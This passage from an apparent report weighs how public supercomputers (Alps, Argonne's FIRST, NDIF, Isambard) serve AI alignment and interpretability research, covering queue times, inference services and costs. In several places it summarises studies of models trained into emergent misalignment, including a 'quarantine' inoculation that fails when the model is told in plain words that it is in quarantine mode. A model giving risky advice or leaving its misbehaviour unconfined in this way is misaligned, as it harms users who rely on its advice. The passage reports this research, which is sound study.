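If each node has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, a 40-node training run has a 4% chance of including a faulty node, and a 1,000-node run has a 63% chance. A patching experiment on one node has little need for the check for faulty nodes, and Schuppli and colleagues made it optional so it would not slow down small development jobs.

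They also propose monitoring tools that show users what a running job is doing. One scores how heavily a job loads its GPUs. The usual utilisation figure shows only how much of the time a GPU was doing something, so a job can show constant high utilisation while most of the chip is idle. An interpretability researcher who runs one short prompt at a time may well be leaving most of the GPU unused, and could run several experiments on it at once.

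### Kubernetes beside Slurm

These tools make batch jobs easier to run, but the jobs still end. Schuppli and colleagues therefore proposed a second system for programs that need to keep running, based on Kubernetes, which is standard software in cloud computing. A user describes what should be running, for example one copy of a model and a web page for sending it questions. Kubernetes starts these programs on suitable machines and restarts them if they crash. It keeps them running until somebody removes them, whereas Slurm requires a time limit for each job.

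Conciatore and colleagues describe a Kubernetes cluster that CSCS had working by 2026. It joins about a dozen of Alps's more than 2,500 nodes to a group of virtual machines on ordinary servers. The virtual machines run databases, web pages and the control software, and the Alps nodes run the models. Slurm still manages the rest of Alps.

On this cluster, a project can get its own isolated space, which CSCS calls a self-managed sandbox. Members use a shared code repository to list the programs they want to run, and the system keeps the running programs matched to that list. They can install whatever they like within their quota, without asking CSCS staff to set it up. An interpretability group could presumably use a sandbox to keep a model loaded for weeks, along with the group's own tools for reading activations.

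CSCS runs a managed inference service for people who only want to send questions to a model. Each model has an endpoint, a network address where a user's program sends prompts and receives answers. The models include two sizes of Apertus, a Swiss language model trained on Alps. Users can request others, but staff first assess how much computing each would need and what it would cost.

A planned third service would let users fine-tune a model by choosing it from a catalogue and uploading a dataset. This could be enough to create a simple model organism. Results would not arrive sooner, because the training would still run as a Slurm job. Researchers who want to change the training method would also gain little from a fixed recipe, and CSCS expects experts to keep using Slurm directly.

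### What CSCS measured

Conciatore and colleagues report a month of measurements on the two Apertus models. They had not yet tuned the software for speed.

| | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between tokens | 42 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |
| Average time for a whole answer | 5.8 seconds | 31.4 seconds at busy times |
| Length of answers | Typically 200 to 500 tokens | Often over 3,000 tokens |
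| Tokens generated in 48 hours | 1 million | 2.5 million |

The smaller model took longer per answer because people used it to write long texts. The larger model began most answers within half a second, though a few took 2.5 seconds to start. Its figures are not fully consistent, since 200 tokens at 42 milliseconds each would take more than eight seconds. Many answers were probably shorter than the typical range suggests.

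By either measure, a researcher waits seconds instead of the hours that a batch job might spend in the queue. But the GPUs that held these models must have been idle for much of the time. At 42 milliseconds per token, one uninterrupted conversation would produce about 4 million tokens in 48 hours, four times as many as all the users of the larger model received. The two days were a Sunday and a Monday in March 2026, so other days might show heavier use.

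Conciatore and colleagues say the Kubernetes cluster has had no unplanned downtime since they created it in September 2025. Their claim is about the cluster as a whole, whose control software runs on the virtual machines. When Alps closes for maintenance, programs that need its GPUs have to wait until the nodes return, so a team planning a live demonstration or a day of adversarial testing should check the maintenance calendar.

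The Kubernetes side is also still poor at work that spans several nodes. When the CSCS team trained a small image classifier on eight GPUs across two nodes, it took 81 seconds under Slurm and 1,165 seconds in the best Kubernetes setup. Most of the gap probably comes from the network. Both jobs sent data over the same cables, but the Slurm job used the fast method built for Alps, while the Kubernetes job used a slower general-purpose one. Such a small model exaggerates the effect because its GPUs spend little time calculating between exchanges of data.

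This problem wouldn't affect a fine-tuning run on one GPU, which exchanges no data between nodes, but the largest models can't avoid it. When the team tried to split one language model across two nodes, slow communication made requests time out. They are working on a fix for both cases.

### From a request to a loaded model

Argonne took another approach and built an inference service on top of the batch queue. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe a toolkit that their laboratory runs on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes with eight A100s each. A request goes through these steps:

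1. The user logs in through Globus, a service that many research institutions use to check identities and move data, and receives an access token that lasts 48 hours.
2. The user's program sends a prompt to a web server called the gateway, in the format that OpenAI uses for its commercial models. Existing evaluation code therefore needs few changes.
3. The gateway checks the user's permissions and passes the request to Globus, which forwards it to the cluster.
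4. If the model is already loaded, it starts to answer at once.
5. If it isn't, FIRST submits an ordinary job to the batch scheduler. The job waits in the queue, gets its nodes and loads the model into GPU memory.
6. The answer returns through Globus and the gateway. The model stays loaded until nobody has used it for two hours, and FIRST then releases the nodes.

Only the first user waits in the queue, and anyone who follows within two hours starts immediately. Users can also check whether a model is running, loading or still queued before choosing one.

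This arrangement wastes less GPU time than a permanent service, but it can still waste a lot. Suppose one person sends a question to a 70-billion-parameter model every 90 minutes, day and night. The model would never be idle long enough for FIRST to release its eight GPUs, so 16 answers each day would use 192 GPU-hours.

Tanikanti and colleagues compared FIRST with sending requests straight to the model server, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one node. At one request per second, the median response took 9.2 seconds through FIRST and 3.0 seconds directly. When they sent 1,000 requests at once, FIRST was faster, with a median of 46.9 seconds against 80.2, and it generated 1,677 tokens per second against 1,054. The researchers attribute this to the gateway, which can hold thousands of waiting requests, whereas the model server's front end handled so many poorly. Newer versions of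 the server may have narrowed the gap.

A user can also submit a file of prompts as a batch job, which loads a copy of the model for that job alone. In one test, this produced 2,117 tokens per second. That speed is not directly comparable with the speed in the interactive test, because answers averaged about 870 tokens in the batch test and 180 in the interactive one. FIRST can load more copies of a model when demand is high. Four copies generated 2.9 times as many tokens as one and cut the median wait from 54.5 seconds to 16.0 seconds.

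In its first ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users. Slightly more than half of these came in just 49 batches, so people evidently used the service for large automated jobs as well as for conversation. Tanikanti and colleagues also describe a team that used over 50,000 requests to compare fifteen models and cut the usual evaluation time by 40%. Their case studies deserve some caution, because one reports that a batch of just over a million tokens, running at 25,000 tokens per second, finished "in under 24 hours". At that speed, a million tokens would take 40 seconds.

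### Evaluations need only text

Most evaluations need only an endpoint that returns text. A researcher doesn't need to see activations to test whether a model flatters its users, gives dangerous advice or changes its answer under pressure. The same endpoint can serve the second model that scores the answers.

Long conversations are more sensitive to delay than single questions, because each turn depends on the one before. A 30-turn test through FIRST would take about four and a half minutes under light load and about 23 minutes under the heaviest load Tanikanti and colleagues tried. A group can still run hundreds of these conversations at once, so the whole evaluation need not take much longer than the slowest conversation.

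Some public services offer this kind of access without a job script. Jetstream, an American research cloud, listed four open-weight models in its *Inference Service Overview* on 6 October 2026. People can use them through a chat page or from their own programs. The service is still under development, and Jetstream warns that it may go offline for a few minutes at a time.

Alignment researchers often need to evaluate a model they have just trained, which won't be in any shared catalogue. At CSCS, they could ask staff to add it to the managed service or host it in a sandbox. At Argonne, an administrator has to set it up. Having an administrator set up a model is reasonable if fifty people will use it for a year, but not if it is a model organism that one person will test and replace the next day.

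Low-rank adaptation can avoid this, because the fine-tuned versions share one unchanged base model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention several serving programs that keep a base model loaded and apply a different small set of added weights for each request. The subliminal-learning sweep described earlier needs 300,000 answers from 60 student models for each animal. FIRST handled about 25 requests per second with a single 8-billion-parameter model. If a shared service could keep up that speed while switching between the students, it would produce the answers for one animal in a little over three hours. Switching would slow the service somewhat, but nobody would have to load 60 separate models.

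### Interpretability needs access to the inside

Researchers can't do activation patching through an endpoint that only accepts and returns text. FIRST runs only functions that its administrators have registered in advance. This prevents anyone from running malicious code on the cluster, but it also prevents researchers from running their own code between two layers of a model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for such experiments. Northeastern University leads it with a $9 million award from NSF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free Python library that can also run experiments on their own computers.

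In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher gives an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and wants to know what happens when three neurons in one layer become very active. The researcher writes a few lines that set those neurons to 10 and ask for the model's output. Instead of running the lines immediately, NNsight records them as a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, which carries out the operations while running its own copy of the model. The altered model inverts its answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The researcher can run the same experiment locally by changing a single setting.

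The recorded list is called an intervention graph. The model's calculation is itself a graph, in which values V, such as activations, pass through operations A, such as layers. The researcher's code adds new values V′ and new operations A′, with two kinds of connection to the model:

getters: G ⊆ V × A′

setters: S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the researcher's code, and a setter carries a result back into the model. These connections must not form a loop. A researcher can read layer 5 and use the result to change layer 20, but can't use layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because the activations at layer 20 already depend on layer 5. That takes two runs, one to read layer 20 and a second to change layer 5.

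The graph also lets many people safely share one copy of the model, because each experiment affects only its own run and users can't alter the stored model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers insert any code. That code could interfere with someone else's experiment, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model.

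Sending an experiment over the network takes some time, but NDIF users don't have to load the model. In the team's tests, remote runs were faster than runs on the researcher's own node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. If the service were busy, users would also wait for other people's requests, but the experiments are so short that ten queued patching runs might finish in seconds, while ten ordinary batch jobs could take all day.

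NDIF suits some kinds of interpretability work much better than others. A patching experiment can compute its result on the server and return only a few numbers. Training a sparse autoencoder on one's own machine requires downloading the activations themselves, estimated earlier at 0.4 TB per layer for 50 million tokens. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the team's tests, that transfer would take nearly two hours, and the 12 TB for a long training run would take more than two days. A batch job that computes the activations and trains on them in the same place is a better choice for this work.

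### Who can use it, and on which models

In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* offered free access keys and models including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A browser tool called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* says users can also load other models on demand, including checkpoints. This would help people who study how a behaviour develops during training or want to look inside a model organism. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that NDIF relies on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to control who may use each model. A group may therefore have to upload its own model there first, which could be awkward if the model behaves dangerously.

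NDIF's service runs at the University of Illinois, but sources differ on which machine it uses. NCSA and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name DeltaAI, while NDIF's *The Fabric* names Delta, including its H200 and A40 nodes. NDIF may have moved or may use both. Either way, its users don't have to join the machine's ordinary queue.

The rules on who may use NDIF are also unclear. *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded computing to people with an American affiliation or collaborator, while *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use. Researchers with neither should register and see whether they get a key before planning a project around NDIF.

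*eDIF* (2025) reports on a small European counterpart, piloted at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The university built a compatible cluster and gave 16 researchers from across Europe access to it. They patched activations in models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The platform stayed stable, and use grew gradually. A pilot this small can't show how the platform would handle demand from all of Europe, but university researchers in the EU have few fast routes to a supercomputer, so a larger version could help them a lot.

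The next table compares the services by what a researcher can do with them.

| Service | What comes back | Can users change activations? | Choice of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSCS managed service | Text | No | Catalogue, with additions after review |
| CSCS sandbox | Whatever the group's software produces | Only with the group's own tools | Any model that fits the quota |
| FIRST | Text, or embeddings for search | No | Models that administrators register |
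| Jetstream | Text | No | Four open-weight models |
| NDIF | Text, activations and other internal values | Yes | Open-weight models, some on demand |

None of these services gives access to the internals of commercial models such as Claude, whose developers keep the parameters secret. NDIF's software could work with such models if the companies agreed.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues hope that shared access will help interpretability researchers study models closer to the most capable ones. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test, although much better open models were available. They suggest that this is partly because large models are hard to run. Researchers also choose small models because they are easier to explain, so free access to a 405-billion-parameter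 model would probably change some of these choices but not all.

### Is this a supercomputing centre's job?

CSCS's staff have serious doubts about how far a centre like theirs should go. Schuppli and colleagues describe its mission as supporting "world-class science requiring large-scale workloads". They also want to help with smaller tasks, but say this mission should guide them when they have to choose.

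Inference services can leave a supercomputer's hardware underused. Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, has an expensive network that lets thousands of GPUs work on one problem, but a model that fits on a single node doesn't use it. Conciatore and colleagues accept that inference often consists of many independent copies of a model, which do not strictly need a supercomputer, and that small services may run more efficiently in an ordinary cloud. Nodes reserved for inference also sit idle when demand is low, for example at night, which conflicts with the centre's aim of keeping the machine full. CSCS is still exploring ways to keep a small fixed group of nodes for inference and borrow more from Slurm at busy times.

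Staff time may be the stronger objection. Research teams want different tools, and the popular ones change quickly. Schuppli and colleagues consider it impractical for a public centre to run all these services for its users, and say CSCS can't promise academics a strict level of service. Sandboxes reduce staff work by passing it to the researchers. This suits a company with its own engineers, but a three-person interpretability group would have to learn Kubernetes before it could start its experiment.

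Long-running services also give the centre more to monitor. CSCS has already caught people trying to run captcha-solving software on its machines. It also bans large-scale downloading from websites without their permission, partly because those sites might block the whole centre. Safety researchers who test AI agents on the open internet could easily break such a rule without meaning harm.

Conciatore and colleagues, however, argue that a model needs more than training to be useful. Somebody also has to fine-tune it, test its safety and keep it available to users. If a national centre supports only the first training run, researchers have to move the model to a commercial cloud for everything else, away from the data and the people who built it. They also think large-scale science and services are becoming harder to separate. For example, a weather model that answers requests on demand could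 produce tens of terabytes within minutes, which only a machine with very fast storage could handle.

The strength of this argument depends on how much data would have to move. Some scientific datasets run to petabytes and are very hard to copy elsewhere. A single checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is only about 140 GB, which takes 19 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. A hundred checkpoints would take 31 hours. A team that has trained a model on Alps and wants to trace how deception emerges during training therefore has a good reason to stay, while a team that wants to study a downloaded Llama model has very little reason to do it there.

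The argument also starts from "sovereign AI", a country's ability to build and control its own models. That is a good reason to provide public inference services but a weaker reason to run them on the country's most expensive machine. At CSCS, though, they take up little of the hardware. A dozen nodes hold about 48 of the centre's 10,752 GPUs, so even if they were idle half the time, only about 0.2% of its capacity would be lost.

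NDIF suggests a sensible way to deal with the staffing problem. Northeastern's team develops the service, and a national centre supplies the GPUs. One specialist team can then support interpretability researchers at many universities, and the centre's staff do not need to become experts in activation patching.

It is hard to say how many nodes such a service should get. Schuppli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no comprehensive framework for evaluating what machine-learning users need or comparing ways to provide it. Their own list of needs comes from working with the Swiss AI community, for whom training large models is a central project. The sandboxes' first users came mainly from the same initiative and built coding assistants, AI agents and document search tools. A centre that learns from users like these will hear far more about text endpoints than about model activations.

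## Safety research on public machines: cases and a worked comparison

Some alignment and interpretability researchers already use public supercomputers. Most published cases are larger than a typical patching experiment, and few papers report how long the researchers waited.

### The NAIRR pilot's first call

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals, in 2024, prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". It listed five aims: testing AI systems, making them reliable while controlling bias, making models more interpretable and private, defending them against adversarial attacks, and ensuring that they fit society's values and meet safety guarantees. An alignment group could have applied under several of these aims without presenting its work as something else.

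The terms also suited small projects. Applicants wrote at most three pages, and winners had up to six months to finish the work. Winners had to send NAIRR about two paragraphs on their progress after one month and again after three, then a three-page final report. But applicants also had to estimate how their computing broke down into independent computations, which is easy for a sweep but hard for experiments that depend on each other.

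NAIRR chose 35 projects, 27 of which received time on NSF-funded machines, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. NCSA adds that most of the 27 used its Delta machine, while the other eight projects used Department of Energy systems such as Summit at Oak Ridge. The topics included language model safety and security, as well as climate, medicine and agriculture. NCSA does not give the number of safety projects or the size of any award, so its announcement doesn't show how much time interpretability research received.

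The winners suggest that NAIRR read its theme broadly:

- Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes three projects, which covered AI substitutes for large simulations, tools for climate research, and trustworthy AI for science.
- Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes one project on robots that work around people and another on monitoring patients in intensive care.
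- The University of Utah's Price College of Engineering names one of its computer scientists, Vivek Srikumar, as a winner. NCSA separately describes doctoral students at Utah who use DeltaAI to test whether compressed language models remain accurate, robust and trustworthy.

The call did allow projects on health, the environment and education as a second priority, so some of these may have won on that basis. The Utah students' work is the closest to the experiments discussed here. People often run a compressed model because it needs less memory, but the results of safety tests on the original may not hold for the compressed version.

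The announcements came too early to report any findings. Papers that acknowledge a computing centre are better evidence of what safety researchers have done with public machines.

### Two projects on Isambard

Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group linked to Cambridge, has used the Isambard machines in Bristol for at least two alignment projects. The first was *Alignment Pretraining*, whose full training runs took roughly 20,000 GPU-hours each.

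Tice and colleagues also tried a version that used much less compute. They trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. They count this stage as the final 1% of training. After ordinary chat training, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout its training and 34.9% for one that had received none of the extra documents.

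If computing time is proportional to the amount of training, the final 1% takes about 200 GPU-hours. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover fifty runs of that final 1%, but only half of one full run.

However, the shortcut may not work for every question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared models trained on written reflections about values from the start with models trained on them only near the end. Late training was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. But only the models trained on the reflections from the start made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. They outscored the late-trained models by about 4 percentage points in the smaller experiment and 19 in the larger one.

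The two studies used different documents, models and tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. A group that experiments only on the last 1% of training could still miss effects that take the whole run to appear.

Geodesic's second project tried to contain emergent misalignment. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, worked in four steps:

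1. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 600 million tokens. Half came from invented documents about a "quarantine" setting in which AI systems may misbehave for research. A new token, which the model had never seen before, marks this setting.
2. They taught the model to hold conversations, using 200,000 examples that never mention the setting.
3. They fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the new token in the prompt.
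4. They tested it without the token, to see whether the bad behaviour had stayed in quarantine.

The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but was not trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. But the quarantine was incomplete. When the researchers told the model in ordinary words that it was in quarantine mode, it gave risky advice 51% of the time. A simpler method, which changes only the prompt during fine-tuning, worked at least as well overall.

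A group could submit this whole chain at once, as with the 144 repair runs described earlier, but choosing the settings can take several rounds, each depending on the results of the last. O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount and type of training text for the 120-billion-parameter model, then applied the same approach to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. It was ineffective on the smaller model and had mixed results on the larger one. Testing whether other settings would work could take a new series of rounds for each size.

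The two papers also don't explain how an unknown group would get this much time. O'Brien and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for granting access, and one of them works there. Tice and colleagues thank the Bristol centre, along with Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference. Neither paper mentions UKRI's open application routes. The papers are good evidence that Isambard suits alignment training, but only weak evidence that alignment researchers can get time on it through the usual routes.

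### Interpretability on 96 GPUs

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used the Argonne computing facility to study models with lenses. A lens turns the activations at one point inside a model into a prediction of the next token, so a researcher can see how the prediction develops from layer to layer.

Training a lens means learning a matrix L that translates the activations into a form the model's last layer can read. If there are d activations, a full matrix and its offsets have d² + d parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues instead use

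L = I + (α/r) B A

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged, and α is a fixed scale. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the lens has 2dr + d parameters. With d at 4,096 and r at 64, the lens has about 528,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. This reduction made it practical to train 482 lenses on a 70-billion-parameter model.

They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, using 96 A100s. This showed that the method runs at that size, but eight steps are far too few to show how useful the finished lenses would be. A test like this is awkward for a computing centre because it needs many GPUs for a short time. If it took an hour, it would use 96 GPU-hours, less than 1% of a Gateway award. But the interactive services described earlier allow at most 32 GPUs, so the group would have to join the batch queue or book the nodes. NDIF is probably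 not an alternative for training hundreds of lenses.

One of their findings also matters for planning experiments. They used lenses to find where toxic language was most visible inside an 8-billion-parameter model, then altered six types of component to reduce it. The types where toxicity was easiest to see tended to be worse places to intervene (rank correlation −0.43). A researcher who altered only the type that looked most promising would have chosen badly. Testing all six types in one round avoids that risk.

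### Apertus, a training run planned in advance

Almost everything about the training of the Swiss language model Apertus was settled before the run began. ISC's *Alps* (2025), the summary of a talk at a supercomputing conference, describes the training of a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model whose description matches the larger version of Apertus. The run used about 40% of the main GPUs on Alps, or roughly 4,300, and 15 trillion tokens of text. A single job could run for up to 48 hours and process up to 500 billion tokens.

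At that rate, the training needed at least 30 jobs. If each took the full 48 hours, they would have run for 60 days and used about 6.2 million GPU-hours. This is a rough estimate, since ISC gives only upper limits for the length of a job and the amount of text it processed.

Each job had to start from the previous job's checkpoint, so the jobs could not overlap. But the team did not need one job's results to decide what the next job should do. Even if every job had waited six hours in a queue, the run would have taken only about an eighth longer.

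### An invented project with 40 rounds

In this hypothetical project, a small group wants to find a fine-tuning method that removes a bad behaviour from a model without harming its other abilities. The group needs 40 dependent rounds, each using four GPUs for two hours. Once it has found a promising method, it starts a sweep of 100 independent runs of the same size, over different models, datasets and seeds.

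The rounds use 320 GPU-hours and the sweep uses 800, for a total of 1,120. After each round, a researcher spends half an hour reading the result and preparing the next run. The formula for the time to an answer gives two and a half hours per round, plus the wait in the queue.

The first column of times in this table applies if somebody is always there to read the result. The second applies to a researcher who works from nine to five on weekdays, starts on a Monday morning and leaves a result until the next working day if they can't finish reading it by five. Jobs still wait in the queue and run at night and on weekends.

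| Wait before each run | 40 rounds, day and night | 40 rounds, office hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 4 days | 17 days |
| 6 hours | 14 days | 56 days |
| 24 hours | 44 days | 70 days |

With a six-minute wait, the researcher completes three rounds a day. With a six-hour wait, a job submitted at 9.30 a.m. finishes at 5.30 p.m., after the researcher has gone home, so the group gets only one result per working day. Increasing the wait from six hours to 24 adds only two weeks to the project, because much of the extra waiting happens while nobody is at work.

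The six-hour case is sensitive to small changes. If the researcher stayed until six each evening, or if the wait fell to five hours, they could fit in two rounds on most days and the project would take four weeks instead of eight. Real waits vary from job to job, so a group with an average wait of six hours would probably take between four and eight weeks. A coding agent that could judge the results as well as a person would come close to the day-and-night figures.

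The sweep uses 71% of the GPU-hours but hardly affects the finishing date. If the centre runs ten of the sweep's jobs at a time, they take 20 hours after the first wait. That adds one day to the project with either of the shorter waits, and two days with the longest.

### Adding the application

Researchers must apply before any of this can start, so the next table adds three application times to the office-hours figures. It also includes the sweep. EuroHPC's target for Regular Access is four months, NAIRR's limit for a Start-Up award is two weeks, and the target for Playground, which only firms can use, is two working days. The totals are in calendar days and could shift slightly if access began midweek.

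| Wait before each run | Two working days to apply | Two weeks | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 20 | 32 | 140 |
| 6 hours | 59 | 71 | 179 |
| 24 hours | 74 | 86 | 194 |

The slowest combination takes nearly ten times as long as the fastest, although both use 1,120 GPU-hours. If the application takes four months, the group spends most of the project waiting for approval. If it takes two weeks or less, the queue usually matters more.

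A bigger award would not help in any of these cases. The project uses 22% of a Playground award or 11% of a Gateway award, so the group could double its computing and still have hours left over.

The group is more likely to run out of time than out of hours. Isambard lists a maximum of three months for Gateway awards. If the group has bad luck and needs 60 rounds instead of 40, these would take 15 weeks with a 24-hour wait. The award would end before the group could start its sweep, with more than 95% of the hours unused.

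### Buying time with GPU-hours

The group can use some of its spare hours to reduce waiting by testing four ideas in each round instead of one. If that halved the number of rounds, the exploration would use 640 GPU-hours instead of 320 and, with a six-hour wait, would finish four weeks sooner. The actual time saved could well be smaller.

Interactive sessions would save even more. The group could complete three rounds per eight-hour session on Isambard-AI and finish the exploration in 14 sessions. With the surcharge, the 40 rounds would use about 600 GPU-hours, including the time the GPUs sit idle while somebody reads.

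The group should also avoid queueing twice in each round. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* used two H100s for training and either added a third to evaluate the model during training or ran the evaluation as a separate job. Adding a third GPU for two hours uses two extra GPU-hours per round, or 80 over the project's 40 rounds. Running 40 separate evaluation jobs, each with a six-hour wait, would add ten days of queueing in total.

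If the group rented GPUs instead, it would probably also pay for time that produced no results. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), a study of privacy in models' internal states, reports about 112 productive hours on rented H100s and 190 hours of idle time, restarts and failed launches. At $3.03 per rented hour, that comes to about $8 per productive hour. With the same share of waste, the invented project's 40 rounds would cost roughly $2,600.

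GPU-hours can still be the limit for larger experiments. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examines how training data leads image generators to produce unsafe pictures. The researchers estimate that the main experiments took 3,400 GPU-hours. These included 21 training runs on eight GPUs each, which used about 2,581 GPU-hours, or 123 per run. A sweep of 100 runs that size would need 12,300 GPU-hours, more than a Gateway award. Further controls took another 2,900 GPU-hours on newer GPUs, nearly as many as the main experiments, so a group planning a similar sweep should keep plenty of hours in reserve.

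### One run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Suppose the group instead wants to train one model from scratch, with a fixed design, and needs 100,000 GPU-hours. The size of the award then matters most, because the run cannot happen without enough hours. Playground would cover 5% of the hours and Gateway 10%, so their short application times don't help. The group needs a route such as EuroHPC's Regular Access or AIRR's AI Open Access.

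The next factor is how many GPUs the group can use at once. With perfect scaling, the run takes 65 days on 64 GPUs and eight days on 512. If the program were only 80% efficient on 512 GPUs, the run would take ten days and use 125,000 GPU-hours, and the group would run out of GPU-hours before it finished.

The application may well take longer than the training, but the group can use those months to prepare its data and test its program on a smaller award.

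The queue matters least. A 24-hour wait before a single job adds one day. If the centre stops jobs after 24 hours, as Isambard-AI does, the run on 512 GPUs needs nine jobs, and a day's wait before each would roughly double the total time. The group can avoid most of this waiting by asking the centre to reserve the nodes, which is easy to justify for a run this large and predictable. Nobody has to be there between jobs, so nights and weekends add no delay.

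*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training the language model of that name took about 250,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000. The first stage of training used 235,000 of these hours and ran at 21% of the GPUs' theoretical top speed. Raising that to 25% would have saved about 37,600 GPU-hours, enough for more than 30 projects like the one with 40 rounds. For a large run, a few weeks of work on efficiency can help more than any change to the queue.

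### Matching experiments to access

The last table matches each type of experiment to the arrangement that seems to suit it best. A match is marked "Evidence" if a published case or measurement supports it, and "Reasoning" if it follows from the centres' rules and the arithmetic above. No case compares the same project under two arrangements, so the evidence shows that an arrangement works but not that it is the best one.

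| Experiment | Suitable arrangement | Basis | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a well-known open model | Shared service such as NDIF | Evidence | Remote runs beat local ones for models with 3 billion parameters or more |
| Patching with special tools or a new model | Interactive session | Mostly reasoning | Interactive jobs started faster in Göttingen, but those records do not follow whole projects |
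| Training probes on saved activations | Departmental machine or slice of a GPU | Reasoning | Runs are short and need little memory |
| Training sparse autoencoders | Short batch jobs on one GPU | Reasoning | They fit into gaps in the schedule |
| Fine-tuning in dependent rounds | Interactive session or rented GPUs | Mostly reasoning | The invented project gives the times, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* gives real rental costs |
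| Evaluation that needs only text | Inference service | Evidence | Argonne's service handled 8.7 million requests in ten months |
| Sweep of independent runs | Batch queue with a job array | Reasoning | The waits overlap |
| Short test on about 100 GPUs | Reserved nodes | Reasoning | Pettyjohn and colleagues needed 96 GPUs for eight training steps |
| Further training of a large base model | Large award on a national machine | Evidence | O'Brien and colleagues did this on Isambard-AI |
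| Full training run | Large award, with nodes reserved if possible | Evidence for the award, reasoning for the reservation | Tice and colleagues used Isambard, and the Swiss team trained Apertus on Alps |
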